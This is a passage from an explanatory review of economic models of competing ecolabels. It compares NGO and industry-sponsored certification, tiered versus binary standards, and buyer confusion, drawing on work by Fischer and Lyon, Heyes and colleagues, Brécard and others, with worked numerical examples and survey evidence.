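Fischer and Lyon also ran simulations in which costs need not be evenly spread. They used the Beta distribution, which can be wide or narrow, symmetric or lopsided, and tested three premiums. The "regular" premium is the familiar ln(1 + s). The "bowed" premium, 0.5 ln(1 + 10s), rises steeply with the first small improvements and then levels off. The "flat" premium, 2 ln(1 + s/4), is lower at first but rises more steadily. The table gives their results for an industry in which most firms have similar, mid-range costs.

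| Premium | Firms with NGO label, no rival | Firms with NGO label, with rival | NGO's response | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53% | About 18% | Tightens | Falls |
| Bowed | 80% | 20% | Loosens | Falls sharply |
| Flat | 16% | 5% | Tightens | Rises |

These results fit the rule about where firms are most concentrated. With the regular premium, the NGO's label alone certifies just over half of the industry. The firms it loses to the association come from the middle of the cost range, where firms are most concentrated, while many of the firms it never certified are in the upper half, where firms become sparser as costs rise. With the bowed premium, the NGO had already certified four-fifths of the industry, so the association has few uncertified firms to recruit and takes most of its members from the NGO's label. With the flat premium, the NGO had certified only a small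 group of low-cost firms, and the association recruits from the much larger group with slightly higher costs.

The usual summary of the paper, that rivalry does harm when firms have similar costs, doesn't hold for the flat premium, even though the firms are the same as in the other two rows. Similar costs lead to harm mainly because they make it likely that a single NGO label already covers much of the industry.

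The same pattern holds when the distribution of costs is lopsided. With the regular premium, entry reduced total improvement where most firms had low costs and a few had high costs, and increased it where the proportions were reversed. (The paper describes distributions by the direction of their tail, so most firms in an industry it calls "skewed toward high costs" have low costs.) Fischer and Lyon restate the finding in the 2016 paper, where they say rivalry is most likely to help when the gap between low-cost and high-cost firms is large and many firms have high costs. A second label then eases the sponsor's dilemma, because the two labels can serve largely separate groups, each with its own standard. When costs are less spread out, the labels are "competing within a tight range", as Fischer and Lyon put it in slides for a 2008 conference.

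In every normal equilibrium in the simulations, the association loosened its standard, the NGO lost members, and both the total number of labelled firms and industry profit rose. Total environmental improvement fell whenever the NGO loosened its standard, but sometimes rose and sometimes fell when the NGO tightened it. An NGO that raises its standard after a rival appears therefore does not necessarily make up for the environmental loss.

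Fischer and Lyon chose the simulated cases to cover a variety of conditions, and they say the set is neither exhaustive nor random. The share of these cases in which entry did harm therefore can't show how often entry does harm in real markets.

### Does rivalry help early and harm later?

From these results, Fischer and Lyon conjecture that the effect of rivalry changes as an industry develops. At first, only a few specialist firms have learned to improve cheaply, and the rest face high costs. A second label should help at this stage, because the NGO would have to weaken its own label to reach most of the industry. As other firms learn, costs become more alike, and the two labels compete for the same firms. Eventually, only a minority of laggards still face high costs. The NGO's label could then cover nearly every firm, and the weaker label would mostly let capable firms do less. If they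 are right, it is best to have more labels early in an industry's development and to merge them later.

The conjecture is plausible, but the model does not establish it. The model describes a single moment, with fixed costs, and the sequence comes from treating separate simulations as stages in one industry's development. The labels may also affect how fast firms learn. A weak label could get hesitant firms to start, after which they find the next step cheaper than they feared, but the label could equally remove their reason to take that step. In the model, the association also has an incentive to keep its label after it becomes harmful, because industry profit is still higher with both labels.

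### The limits that Fischer and Lyon list

Fischer and Lyon acknowledge that their model leaves things out, and they give most attention to how it treats the premium. In the model, the premium buyers pay for the NGO's label does not depend on whether a cheaper label is available. In reality, buyers may treat the two labels as substitutes, in which case the industry label would reduce the NGO label's premium as well as its membership. The model also does not let the NGO campaign against the industry association's label to reduce demand for it, as NGOs have done. In 2005, a group of them bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that called the Sustainable Forestry Initiative "a historic greenwashing effort".

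The firms in the model are simplified too. All start from the same environmental record, none is large enough to influence prices, and none enters or leaves the industry. A standard in the model requires a given amount of improvement relative to a firm's starting point, whereas many real labels require an absolute level of performance. Under such a label, a firm that was already clean could qualify at almost no cost, and sponsors would have to consider how firms differ in both starting points and costs. Fischer and Lyon expect this to make the environmental effect of rivalry even harder to predict.

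They also limit each sponsor to one pass-or-fail standard, leave out government labels, and do not analyze what happens if one sponsor commits to a standard before the other. The last omission matters because an NGO that moved first could take the association's likely response into account.

Testing the theory would require data on how each label's market share changes when another label enters, and on how much firms actually change their practices to earn each label. Outsiders cannot easily observe a firm's cost of improvement, so Fischer and Lyon suggest using the spread of firm sizes in an industry as a proxy. In 2014, they judged that such a test would need a substantial database of labels, and that too little was known to say how an industry's structure affects its labels' performance.

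## Do the results hold under other assumptions about labels, firms and buyers?

In the 2014 model, each sponsor can offer only one pass-or-fail standard, and a weaker label has no effect on what buyers pay for products with the stricter one. *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2019) drops both assumptions. An earlier version, the 2016 working paper, also covers competition between pass-or-fail labels.

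### A market with two types of firm

The newer model has only two types of firm, low-cost and high-cost, with many small firms of each. Meeting a standard of s costs a firm θs², so each further unit of improvement costs more than the last. Buyers differ in how much they will pay for improvement, so the price of a labelled product depends on how many such products are for sale and on what other labels require.

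In a hypothetical example, 100 buyers value a unit of improvement at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $1. Ten low-cost firms have a θ of 0.01 and 20 high-cost firms have a θ of 0.02. Each firm sells one product.

If all 30 firms have a label, their products go to the 30 buyers who care most, and the least keen of these values a unit at $0.70. A product that meets the weaker standard, r, therefore sells for 0.7r. If the low-cost firms meet a stricter standard, s, they sell to the ten keenest buyers, who will all pay at least $0.90 for each extra unit. The stricter label's price is

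0.7r + 0.9(s − r), or 0.9s − 0.2r

Raising the weaker standard lowers this price because it makes the two kinds of product more alike.

A low-cost firm will take the stricter label if the extra price covers the extra cost:

0.9(s − r) ≥ 0.01(s² − r²)

Dividing both sides by s − r gives s + r ≤ 90. If the weaker standard rises by one unit, the strictest standard that low-cost firms will accept therefore falls by one unit. High-cost firms lose money if all 30 firms meet a standard above 35.

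The table shows what happens in this market under each arrangement, calculated from Fischer and Lyon's formulas.

| Who offers labels | Standard met by low-cost firms | Standard met by high-cost firms | Total improvement | Industry profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGO, binary | 35 | 35 | 1,050 | $122.50 |
| Association, binary | 21 | 21 | 630 | $220.50 |
| Both, binary | 69 | 21 | 1,110 | $220.50 |
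| NGO, tiered | 55 | 35 | 1,250 | $122.50 |
| Association, tiered | 45 | 15 | 750 | $292.50 |
| Both, tiered | 45 | 17.5 | 800 | $290.00 |

### What a sole sponsor does with tiers

An NGO with a single binary label has to choose between a standard of 90, which only the ten low-cost firms would meet, and one of 35, which all 30 would meet. The first gives 900 units of improvement and the second 1,050, so the NGO chooses 35.

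With two tiers, the NGO can require more of the low-cost firms without losing the high-cost ones. If the lower tier is set at r, the top tier can be no higher than 90 − r, so total improvement is at most 10(90 − r) + 20r, or 900 + 10r. This grows with r because there are more high-cost firms than low-cost ones. The NGO therefore raises the lower tier to 35, the most that high-cost firms will accept, and sets the top tier at 55.

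If most firms had low costs, the same trade would reduce total improvement, and the NGO might do better with one strict label. A second tier also doesn't help the NGO if the two types of firm have similar costs, because low-cost firms would then not accept a stricter standard than high-cost firms could already meet.

The association uses tiers differently, setting the top tier at 45, the standard that earns low-cost firms the most. High-cost firms would earn the most from a standard of 17.5, but the association sets the lower tier at 15 because a laxer lower tier raises the price of top-tier products. In the working paper, an association that can offer tiers never wants a single standard that both types of firm meet.

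For both sponsors, tiers are most attractive when many firms have high costs and the cost gap is large. The published version adds that a sole NGO sometimes sets the standards that are best for society, while a sole association never does.

### Rivalry with one standard each

Suppose the two sponsors compete, with one standard each. In the normal equilibrium, the association sets a standard of 21, the same as it would set alone. The NGO sets a standard of 69, the strictest that low-cost firms will accept when the association's label is also available. Total improvement is 1,110, slightly more than the 1,050 the NGO would achieve with its own binary label.

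Fischer and Lyon find that rival labels can beat a sole binary NGO label only if the cost gap is so wide that high-cost firms, as a group, would lose money by adopting the standard that is most profitable for low-cost firms. In the example, the high-cost firms' θ must be more than about 1.56 times the low-cost firms'. If it were only 1.4 times, a sole NGO label could get 1,500 units by requiring 50 from every firm, while the two rival labels would produce about 1,180.

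In a normal equilibrium, high-cost firms must also be the majority. The association's label makes high-cost firms do more than they would with only a strict label, but the NGO has to relax its standard by the same amount. This is worthwhile only if the high-cost firms outnumber the low-cost firms, which then do less.

The gap can't be too wide either. Above a ratio of about 2.2, the association would prefer a label that only low-cost firms could meet, and the normal equilibrium disappears. Under some further conditions, a reverse equilibrium is then possible, in which the association sets the most profitable standard for low-cost firms and the NGO sets a weaker one, the strictest that high-cost firms would adopt. This is better than a sole NGO label only if the NGO alone would have chosen a weak standard for all firms.

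In the normal equilibrium, once the NGO has settled on 69, the association could gain by cutting its own standard from 21 to 15. The low-cost firms would stay with the NGO and receive a higher price, and industry profit would rise to about $235. The NGO would then tighten its standard to 75, the association's best response would be to return to 21, and the cycle would start again. The working paper avoids this cycle by comparing the association's profits after the NGO has adjusted, which amounts to letting the association move first. The conclusion about rivalry depends on this assumption, because standards of 69 and 15 would produce only 990 units of improvement, less than the NGO achieves alone.

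### Rivalry with tiers

When both sponsors can offer tiers, the model has one stable outcome, whatever the mix of firms. Both sponsors offer the same two tiers, each set at the level most profitable for one type of firm. In the example, the tiers are 45 and 17.5. Total improvement is 800, less than the NGO would achieve with its own tiered label (1,250) or its binary one (1,050).

The NGO loses its power over the top tier because low-cost firms now have a better alternative. When the NGO's tiered label is the only one, these firms accept a standard of 55 because their alternatives are the NGO's lower tier, which earns them no more, or no label at all. The association now offers them a standard of 45, and by definition no other standard earns them more, so any stricter tier would attract nobody. When labels are binary, the NGO can hold the top of the market because a rival with only one standard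 could not offer 45 without abandoning the high-cost firms.

The NGO still influences the lower tier somewhat. The association would prefer to set that tier at 15 because that helps top-tier prices, but the high-cost firms would earn more at 17.5. They would accept an NGO label set at 17.5, and the association couldn't win them back with a weaker standard. Competition from the NGO therefore adds 50 units to what the association would achieve alone.

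Firms would behave the same way under other arrangements, such as the association offering only the top tier and the NGO only the lower one. Fischer and Lyon rule these arrangements out by requiring each sponsor's choice to make sense even if the other makes a small mistake. If the association mistakenly set its top tier at 44, the NGO could add a tier at 46 and keep the low-cost firms there, so it would not offer only the lower tier.

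The prediction of identical tiered labels does not fit most real markets well, because many labels are binary and NGOs often want stricter standards than industry does. Fischer and Lyon acknowledge this and suggest several reasons. Firms' costs may vary too little to justify tiers, shoppers may find tiers confusing, or tiers may cost too much to run. Where buyers pay no premium, labels may depend on NGO campaigns that need a simple message. The market for labels may also still be changing, and Fischer and Lyon expect it to move towards business-led standards, and perhaps eventually to a single label that several interest groups govern jointly.

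Another possible reason is trust. In *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabels*, an early draft of the study, Fischer and Lyon note that they assume buyers value a given standard equally whoever sponsors it. The result is quite sensitive to this assumption. In the example, a top-tier product sells for $37. If buyers would pay $1 more for the NGO's mark, the NGO could raise its top tier from 45 to 55 without losing the low-cost firms. A trust premium of less than 3% would allow a 22% stricter standard because a firm's profit changes little when the standard is close to its most profitable level.

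The draft also concluded that if new firms could enter the market freely, the association would give up its label and the NGO would set a single strict standard. The published version instead reports that the tiered outcome persists when new firms enter.

### A deal that both sponsors would prefer

Both sponsors could do better than this outcome by agreeing on standards. Fischer and Lyon show that there is always a pair of tiers, further apart than the competitive ones, that raises industry profit without reducing total improvement. Low-cost firms improve more and high-cost firms less, and the wider gap between their products supports a higher price for the better one.

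In the example, tiers of 47.5 and 16.25 would keep improvement at 800 and raise industry profit from $290 to $291.25. Tiers of about 48.5 and 16.8 would instead keep profit at $290 and raise improvement to about 821. Any pair between these two would benefit both sponsors.

The gains are small, at 0.4% of profit or 2.6% of improvement, and the sponsors would need a way to enforce the agreement. Low-cost firms would still earn more under a standard of 45, and high-cost firms under a standard of 17.5, so a sponsor that broke the agreement could recruit them. Merging the labels would remove this incentive, but high-cost firms would have some reason to object because they earn slightly less under the agreement than under competition.

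### Why the two models disagree about profit

Rivalry between the labels always raises industry profit in the 2014 model, even compared with having only an industry label, but never does in the newer model with binary labels. In the newer model's example, profit is $220.50 with or without the NGO's label.

This is mostly because all the low-cost firms are identical, so the NGO can work out the highest standard they will accept and set it. At a standard of 69, each low-cost firm earns $10.29, the same as it would at 21, so the NGO's label brings the industry no gain. In the 2014 model, costs differ from firm to firm, so only the highest-cost member of the NGO's label is indifferent between the two labels, and every other member is better off.

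The price effect also matters in a reverse equilibrium, where the NGO's label is the weaker one. The association would have preferred to label only the low-cost firms. The NGO's label gives high-cost firms no profit but lowers the price of products with the stricter label, so the industry is worse off.

Real firms are rarely identical, even within a group, so the strict "never" result probably depends on having exactly two types of firm. The price effect is more realistic, though, so an industry with a strong label of its own might gain or lose from an NGO's label. In both models, an association gains by entering against an NGO. In the example, the association's binary label raises industry profit from $122.50 to $220.50.

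### When every firm has the same costs

The disagreement about profit disappears if all firms have the same costs. Li and van 't Veld (2015) find in *Green, greener, greenest* that an industry sponsor is then indifferent both to rivalry and to whether labels have tiers.

Suppose one label adds $3 to the cost of each product and a stricter one adds $8. Firms would switch to the stricter label if its products sold for more than $5 extra, until the difference fell back to $5, and would leave it if they sold for less. Firms therefore earn the same profit under every label in use, so the association has no reason to protect a particular label. According to Fischer and Lyon, it cares only that at least one standard is at the level that makes the labelled market as large as possible.

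An NGO does care, because stricter labels still produce more improvement. In Li and van 't Veld's model, an NGO always wants to introduce a label to compete with an industry one, and they suggest this explains why the two kinds so often coexist. Whether environmental sponsors would add tiers or compete with one another depends on how willingness to pay is distributed among buyers.

Assuming that all firms have equal costs removes the conflict between low-cost firms, which want a strict label, and high-cost firms, which want a lax one. That conflict drives both of Fischer and Lyon's models. The assumption fits industries where all firms use much the same technology, but it fits forestry less well, since protecting a stream costs more on steep ground.

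### When two large firms choose between the labels

So far, no firm has been large enough to affect prices. Li considers a market where two identical firms compete on price and every buyer buys from one of them. The NGO announces its standard first, the association responds, and the firms then choose labels and set prices.

If both firms adopted the same label, they would sell identical products and compete the price down to cost, leaving nothing to pay for the investment that the label required. Only one firm ever improves, while the other stays at the legal minimum. The second firm benefits when its competitor improves more, because their products become less close substitutes and both firms can charge more.

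On its own, the NGO raises its standard until the firm with the label makes no profit. When the association enters, it seeks the standard that maximises the two firms' combined profit. The result depends on c, the amount that each unit of improvement adds to the cost of every item. Buyers will pay between a and b for each unit of improvement. If c is below the average, (a + b)/2, the association prefers a weaker standard than the NGO's, and total improvement falls. If c is above the average, the association would like products to differ even more than they do under the NGO's standard, but the labelled firm would then lose money. The association therefore sets the same standard as the NGO would have set alone, and its entry does not change the outcome.

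Suppose buyers value a unit of improvement at between $1 and $2. If a unit adds $1 to the cost of each item, Li's formulas imply that rivalry reduces total improvement by 37.5% and raises industry profit by 56%. If it adds $2, rivalry changes neither. In the first case, buyers and firms together gain from rivalry, so a government that put little weight on the environment would welcome it.

Rivalry between labels never increases improvement in this model because there are only two firms, and the second will not improve under any combination of labels. Adding a weaker label therefore cannot lead another firm to improve. Li's result applies better to a market with a few dominant sellers than to one with thousands of forest owners.

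### When NGOs compete over issues

Some competing labels address different problems. A British shopper can choose between PG Tips tea, which carries the Rainforest Alliance's environmental label, and the Co-operative's tea, whose Fairtrade label concerns how much of the profit reaches growers. *Social Labeling by Competing NGOs* (Heyes and Martin, 2017) analyses this kind of competition when every sponsor is an NGO.

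Martin's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2017), sets out the model. He places issues around a circle and spaces the NGOs evenly along it. Each buyer has a favourite issue on the circle. Buyers will pay v(s) for a product that meets standard s, less an amount that grows with the distance between their favourite issue and the label's. A product can carry only one label, and meeting the standard adds c(s) to its cost. Each NGO wants to maximise the total social benefit from products sold under its label, which is b(s) per product times the number sold.

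If there are n equally strict labels, each has a share 1/n of the buyers. An NGO that tightens its standard gains b′(s)/n from the buyers it keeps, but its label becomes a worse bargain, and some buyers move to a neighbouring label. It stops tightening when

b′(s)/n = b(s) · (c′(s) − v′(s))

The left side is positive, so c′(s) must be greater than v′(s), which means that at the margin, improvement costs more than buyers will pay for it. Firms that could prove their own good conduct would stop improving sooner, where c′(s) = v′(s). As the number of labels grows, the left side shrinks towards zero and the NGOs' standards fall towards that level.

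For example, if b(s) and v(s) both equal s and c(s) equals s²/2, firms would choose a standard of 1. Two competing NGOs would each set 1.37, four would each set 1.21, and ten would each set 1.09.

Heyes and Martin describe competition between a fixed number of NGOs as a "race to the top", but they find that new entrants push standards down. In a wide range of settings, the market ends up with too many labels, each too strict, whereas the usual worry is that competition between labels leads to a race to the bottom. If standards start out too high, some additional labels can be useful because they lower standards.

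The result follows from what the sponsors want and what they compete over. Each NGO in Heyes and Martin's model counts only the good its own label does, whereas the NGO in Fischer and Lyon's model also counts improvement under its rival's label. No sponsor in Heyes and Martin's model works for the industry, and none offers an easier label on the same issue. The model is therefore of little use for understanding a contest like the one between the Forest Stewardship Council and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. It is more relevant to an NGO deciding whether to launch another label.

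NGOs can also choose how many issues a label covers. Heyes and Martin (2018), in *Inefficient NGO labels*, contrast the Smithsonian's label for bird-friendly products with a broader one for wildlife-friendly products. They find that an established NGO may narrow its label to keep competitors out, and that this leaves society worse off.

### The models side by side

The table compares these models with the two from the previous section. In the versions compared, all of them assume that buyers know what each label requires. Ben Youssef and Abderrazak also consider buyers who do not know this, and reach a different result.

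| Model | Assumptions that drive the result | Verdict on rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Lyon, 2014 | Costs vary from firm to firm; one label does not affect the price of another | An industry label can raise or lower the improvement an NGO achieves alone; industry profit always rises |
| Fischer and Lyon, 2016, binary labels | Two types of firm; the labels affect each other's prices | Beats a sole NGO label only with a wide cost gap and, in the normal equilibrium, a high-cost majority; industry profit is never higher than with a sole industry label |
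| Fischer and Lyon, 2019, tiered labels | Each sponsor can serve both types of firm | Less improvement than the NGO would achieve alone |
| Li and van 't Veld | All firms have the same costs | The industry sponsor is indifferent; an NGO always wants to enter against an industry label |
| Li | Two firms with market power, only one of which ever improves | Improvement is the same as with a sole NGO label, or lower |
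| Ben Youssef and Abderrazak | Two firms; only one can use each label | A second label always increases improvement |
| Heyes and Martin | NGOs address different issues, and each counts only its own label's benefit | Standards are stricter than firms would choose, and each new label lowers them; there are often too many labels |

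## What happens when buyers cannot tell strict labels from weak ones?

The models of label entry assume that buyers are fully informed. In these models, an NGO's label earns a higher premium only because it is stricter, not because buyers trust the NGO more than the industry, so the models cannot explain why one label would be more credible than another.

Real buyers know much less. *But What Does it Mean?* (Heyes, Kapur and colleagues, 2018) cites a Dutch test of how well people understood labels they recognised. The share who adequately understood a label ranged from 9% to 91%, depending on the label.

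### Who displays a label affects what it means

In *Label Confusion*, Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2010) model buyers who know that a label has a standard but not how strict it is. This assumption describes shoppers better than companies that buy raw materials, which have good reason to find out how strict a label is.

Buyers who don't know how strict a label is have to judge the product and the standard at the same time. A low-emission label on a small hybrid suggests that the car is clean, but the same label on a large SUV suggests that the label is easy to get. Harbaugh and his co-authors call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he would not join a club with standards low enough to admit him.

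In an invented example, a product's quality is 0, 5 or 10. A lax standard requires 5 and a strict one requires 10, and buyers think a label is equally likely to use either standard. Firm A has a good reputation, so buyers give it a 60% chance of quality 10, a 30% chance of 5 and a 10% chance of 0. Firm B has a bad reputation, so buyers give it a 10% chance of quality 10, a 30% chance of 5 and a 60% chance of 0.

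| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected quality before buyers hear of any label | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance that the standard is strict, once the firm displays the label | 40% | 20% |
| Expected quality with the label | 9 | 7 |
| Expected quality if buyers know the label is strict | 10 | 10 |

Firm B had a 40% chance of meeting a lax standard and only a 10% chance of meeting a strict one. When it has a label, the odds are therefore four to one that the standard is lax. Uncertainty lowers firm A's expected quality by one unit and firm B's by three, so a firm with a bad reputation that has improved gains the most from a label that buyers understand.

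Uncertainty about a label's strictness can also stop firms from certifying. Suppose certification costs as much as firm B would gain from a five-unit rise in its expected quality. Firm B would certify if buyers knew the label was strict, because the label would raise its expected quality by 7.5 units. It would not certify if the label's strictness were unknown, because the rise would be only 4.5 units. But if buyers expected firm B to get the label whenever it could, they would lower their estimate of its quality to 1 if it went without. The label would then be worth six units, and firm B would certify. Whether firms adopt a label can therefore depend on what buyers expect.

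More labels make the problem worse. If buyers cannot rank the labels, any one of them proves only that a firm has met the easiest standard. Suppose that quality and standards are both spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that every firm able to get a label does so. With n labels, the model's formulas give an expected quality of

(n + 3) / (2(n + 2)) with a label, and 1 / (n + 2) without one

With a single label, buyers expect a quality of 0.67 from a labeled product and 0.33 from an unlabeled one. With 30 labels, roughly the number that Harbaugh and colleagues counted for forest products, they expect 0.52 and 0.03. Buyers then learn almost nothing from a label, since the average product has a quality of 0.5, but firms still pay for one because buyers expect so little of unlabeled products.

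When there is one label and many firms, buyers can judge how strict the label is by how many firms use it, because a strict label will have few members. With two labels, firms have a reason to choose tactically. Suppose buyers know that one label is strict and the other lax, but not which is which, and expect each firm to take the strictest label it can get. If firms A and B display different labels, buyers will think there is an 86% chance that A's is the strict one, and will estimate A's quality at 9.3 and B's at 5.7. If both display the same label, buyers will estimate both at 7. Firm B therefore wants to share A's label, even if B qualifies for a stricter one, and A wants a different label from B. This gives sponsors a reason to recruit respected firms first.

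Buyers who don't know a label's standard can use its sponsor to judge how strict it is. Suppose they think an NGO's label has a 90% chance of being strict and an industry label a 10% chance. They would then estimate firm B's quality at 8.8 with the NGO's label and 6.4 with the industry label. An NGO's label could therefore be more credible, provided that buyers are right about which sponsors are strict. Research summarised by LSE Business Review suggests that the sponsor is a useful guide to the strength of a label's rules.

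Quality is fixed in this model, so it shows what buyers learn from labels but not whether labels make firms improve.

### How confusion helps the middling product

Brécard (2014), in *Consumer confusion over the profusion of eco-labels*, assumes that buyers take any label as a sign of quality but cannot tell how much quality each one represents. The greenest firm then loses business to the firm with the weaker label, because buyers treat the two labels as equal.

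This worked example uses a later version of the model. Three firms sell one product each. One product has no label, one has a weak label and one has a strict label. All buyers value a unit of quality at $1, but some prefer the theme of one label, such as health, and others prefer the theme of the other, such as climate. A product of quality q costs q²/2 to make. The table, calculated from the model's formulas, compares informed buyers with confused ones who believe both labelled products have a quality of 2.

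| Product | True quality | Price, informed buyers | Share, informed buyers | Price, confused buyers | Share, confused buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | 1 | $0.67 | 17.8% | $0.71 | 20.8% |
| Weak label | 1.5 | $1.90 | 51.4% | $2.42 | 64.6% |
| Strict label | 2.5 | $3.90 | 30.8% | $3.42 | 14.6% |

When buyers cannot tell the labels apart, the strict label's share halves, even though its price falls. The weak label gains customers even though its price rises. The unlabelled product also gains slightly, and the average quality sold falls from 1.72 to 1.54.

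Confusion can benefit the environment. If buyers thought both labelled products had a quality of 2.4, enough of them would give up the unlabelled product to raise average quality to 1.73, slightly higher than with informed buyers. The strict label would still lose customers.

Sponsors that foresee the confusion will change their standards. Suppose that buyers judge both labels by the average of the two standards, and that a firm sets the weaker one itself. The firm will choose the lowest possible quality, which is 1 in the model, because buyers will credit it with part of the NGO's strictness. The NGO will set a standard of 1.80, compared with 2.65 if buyers could tell the labels apart. It gains less from tightening its standard because each extra unit raises buyers' opinion of its own label by only half a unit and raises their opinion of the firm's label by the same amount.

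Ben Youssef and Abderrazak favour a second label when buyers are informed, but they find that uninformed buyers ignore the labels and go by price, and that firms then offer lower quality.

### When cheaper information does harm

This suggests that sponsors and governments should explain labels to the public, but Heyes and colleagues show that an incomplete explanation can backfire. In their model, buyers know that one label is stricter but have to spend time or money to find out which, so only those who care a lot about the environment do.

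In an example calculated from their formulas, the strict label requires 11 units of improvement and the weak one 9. Goods cost nothing to make, and unlabelled goods have no improvement and are free. Buyers value a unit of improvement at amounts spread evenly from $0.50 to $1.50. When both labelled goods have the same price, a buyer who learns which label is which gets 11 units instead of an average of 10. Learning is therefore worthwhile only for buyers who value the extra unit at more than the cost of finding out.

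| Cost of learning | $1.50 | $1.20 | $1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price with strict label | $7.50 | $9.00 | $2.50 |
| Price with weak label | $7.50 | $9.00 | $0.75 |
| Buyers who choose the strict label | 37.5% | 45% | 62.5% |
| Buyers who choose the weak label | 37.5% | 15% | 37.5% |
| Buyers who choose unlabelled goods | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| Average improvement | 7.5 | 6.3 | 10.25 |

When it costs $1.50 to find out which label is strict, no buyers do so, and those who buy labelled goods pick a label at random. When it costs $1.20, 30% of buyers find out and will accept only the strict label. The seller with the strict label can then charge more, and the seller with the weak label matches the price to avoid revealing that its label is weak. The higher price drives another 15% of buyers to unlabelled goods, and the harm from this outweighs the benefit of buyers switching to the strict label.

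At $1.00, too few uninformed buyers remain for copying to be profitable. The seller with the weak label cuts its price instead, and everyone can tell the labels apart by the large gap in prices. The two sellers then compete openly, and labelled goods become cheap enough for everyone to buy.

Heyes and his co-authors suggest that an NGO may therefore want its label to be imperfectly understood. This makes sense only if the NGO cannot make information easy enough to get, because full understanding gives the best result of the three.

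The harmful middle case also depends on how buyers treat small price differences. The model assumes that buyers infer nothing about quality from a small price gap. The seller with the weak label could therefore undercut its rival by a few cents and win all the uninformed buyers, which would start a price war. The two prices stay equal only if buyers also overlook small differences when choosing what to buy.

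### What buyers say about sponsors and auditors

An online survey in the United Kingdom provides evidence on whether buyers trust some sponsors more than others. Researchers invited 1,513 people, chosen to match the population on 12 characteristics, and 1,278 replied. Respondents reported how much they trusted government, environmental NGOs and private companies to provide credible information about climate change, whether eco-labels affected what they bought, and how likely each of five labels was to influence them in a shop.

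People with more trust in government had 31% higher odds of reporting that labels affected their purchases, and people with more trust in NGOs had 18% higher odds. (Higher odds are not the same as an equal rise in probability.) For the three labels sponsored by a government or an NGO, the odds of being influenced were 31% to 58% higher among people with more trust in government and 20% to 56% higher among people with more trust in NGOs.

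Trust in business showed the opposite pattern. The table shows how the odds of being influenced by each label changed with greater trust in business, and how the researchers classified each label.

| Label | Sponsor | Outside certification | Change in odds with more trust in business |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy label | Government | No | −19% |
| EU Flower | Government | Yes | −19% |
| Forest Stewardship Council | NGO | Yes | −15% |
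| Soil Association organic | Business association | Yes | −19% |
| Mobius Loop (recycling) | Business association | No | No significant change |

The researchers concluded that a trusted sponsor does not need outside certification, while a distrusted one can use it to win people over. People who distrusted business were more willing than others to use the Soil Association's label, which has outside auditors, but no more willing to use the Mobius Loop, which has none.

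The survey only weakly supports this idea, though the idea is plausible. It compares just two industry labels, and they differ in many other ways. The Soil Association's label promises organic food, which many shoppers buy for their own health, while the other is a general recycling symbol. The Soil Association is also a charity that campaigns for organic farming, so many shoppers may not think of its label as an industry one. If it counts as an NGO, the survey includes no industry label with outside auditors.

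The finding about trusted sponsors is no better supported. It relies on the EU energy label, which the law requires on many appliances and which helps buyers save on electricity. The survey included no NGO label without outside certification. People with more trust in government and in NGOs also tended to use all five labels more, including the two classified as industry labels. They may care more about the environment or about labels in general. The survey also recorded what people said they would do, not what they bought.

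A better test would show people identical products and randomly vary the sponsor's name and the presence of an outside auditor. Two recent experiments varied other label features, but their results are still relevant to the theory of confusion.

*Tier count in traffic-light eco-labels* (Ansink and Klapwijk, 2026) analyses a 2020 online experiment in which 619 Americans chose between rolls of trash bags. Some saw a label with two levels, red and green, and others saw one with a yellow level in between. When they were later asked to compare two bags that differed only in price, 42.8% of the two-level group thought one was greener, compared with 27.8% of the three-level group. The more detailed label apparently made people less inclined to guess from price which bag was greener.

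But buyers valued the middle level almost as much as the top one. With price and thickness held equal, a yellow label raised the chance that people would choose a product by about 17 percentage points compared with a red label, and a green label raised it by about 21 points. This is close to what Brécard assumes about rival labels, although here the colours made the ranking obvious. Ansink and Klapwijk also warn that adding a level can mislead buyers. Two products with greenness scores of 0.18 and 0.22 are almost the same, but a new boundary at 0.20 would give them different colours, and some buyers would pay too much for the difference.

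Özdemir Oluk (2024), in *Transparency of Carbon-Neutral Labels*, tested whether buyers reward a label for disclosing more. One group of British tea drinkers saw an ordinary carbon-neutral label. Two other groups saw labels that stated how much of the neutrality came from cutting emissions and how much from offsets, which are payments for reductions made elsewhere. Willingness to pay did not differ significantly between the ordinary and the detailed labels. If anything, people would pay more for a label with a higher share of offsets, although critics doubt that offsets do as much good as direct cuts. People who found the detailed label more confusing than the ordinary one also liked it less. Publishing the details of a strict standard may therefore bring its sponsor little benefit unless buyers can quickly see that it is strict.

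### What an industry sponsor gains from outside auditors

An outside audit can help an industry sponsor a lot, even though it does not show how demanding the standard is. Suppose buyers know that an industry label is lax and think there is an even chance that the association gives it to any member that asks. In the earlier example, they would estimate firm B's quality at 3.6. An audit that removed this doubt would raise their estimate to 6.25 without any change in the standard.

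Members have to pay for the audits, and those that had been cheating have to start complying or leave. This helps the environment. But members that already comply do not have to do anything more, so they will usually prefer an audit to a stricter standard.

The industry gains even more if buyers take the audit as proof of strictness. Firm B's estimated quality could then rise towards 10, the value of a label that buyers know to be strict. Part of this gain would come from the NGO, because two audited labels look more alike than an audited one and an unaudited one. In Brécard's terms, the audit would reduce one kind of confusion and increase another. We don't know whether buyers make this mistake, because the British survey had no question about what people thought certification proved.

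An NGO that buyers already trust may gain few customers by hiring auditors. It still needs auditors, because without checks firms could use the label without meeting the standard.

### What an NGO gains or risks by attacking a rival label

An NGO can also try to end the confusion by publicly criticising the other label, as forest campaigners did with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. If buyers learn from the criticism which label is strict, the NGO's members can charge more and firms have more reason to join. In the three-product example, the strict label's share doubles when buyers are informed rather than confused.

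The effect on the environment is less certain, because an attack also reduces the reward for firms that would otherwise make small improvements. Fischer and Lyon's 2014 model does not include such attacks, but its formulas can show their effect. Suppose that, in their worked example, an attack cuts the premium for the industry's label by 20% and neither sponsor changes its standard.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
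|---|---|---|
| Firms with the NGO's label | 8.4% | 10.9% |
| Firms with the industry's label | 42.3% | 27.7% |
| Firms with no label | 49.3% | 61.5% |
| Total improvement | 1.40 | 1.40 |

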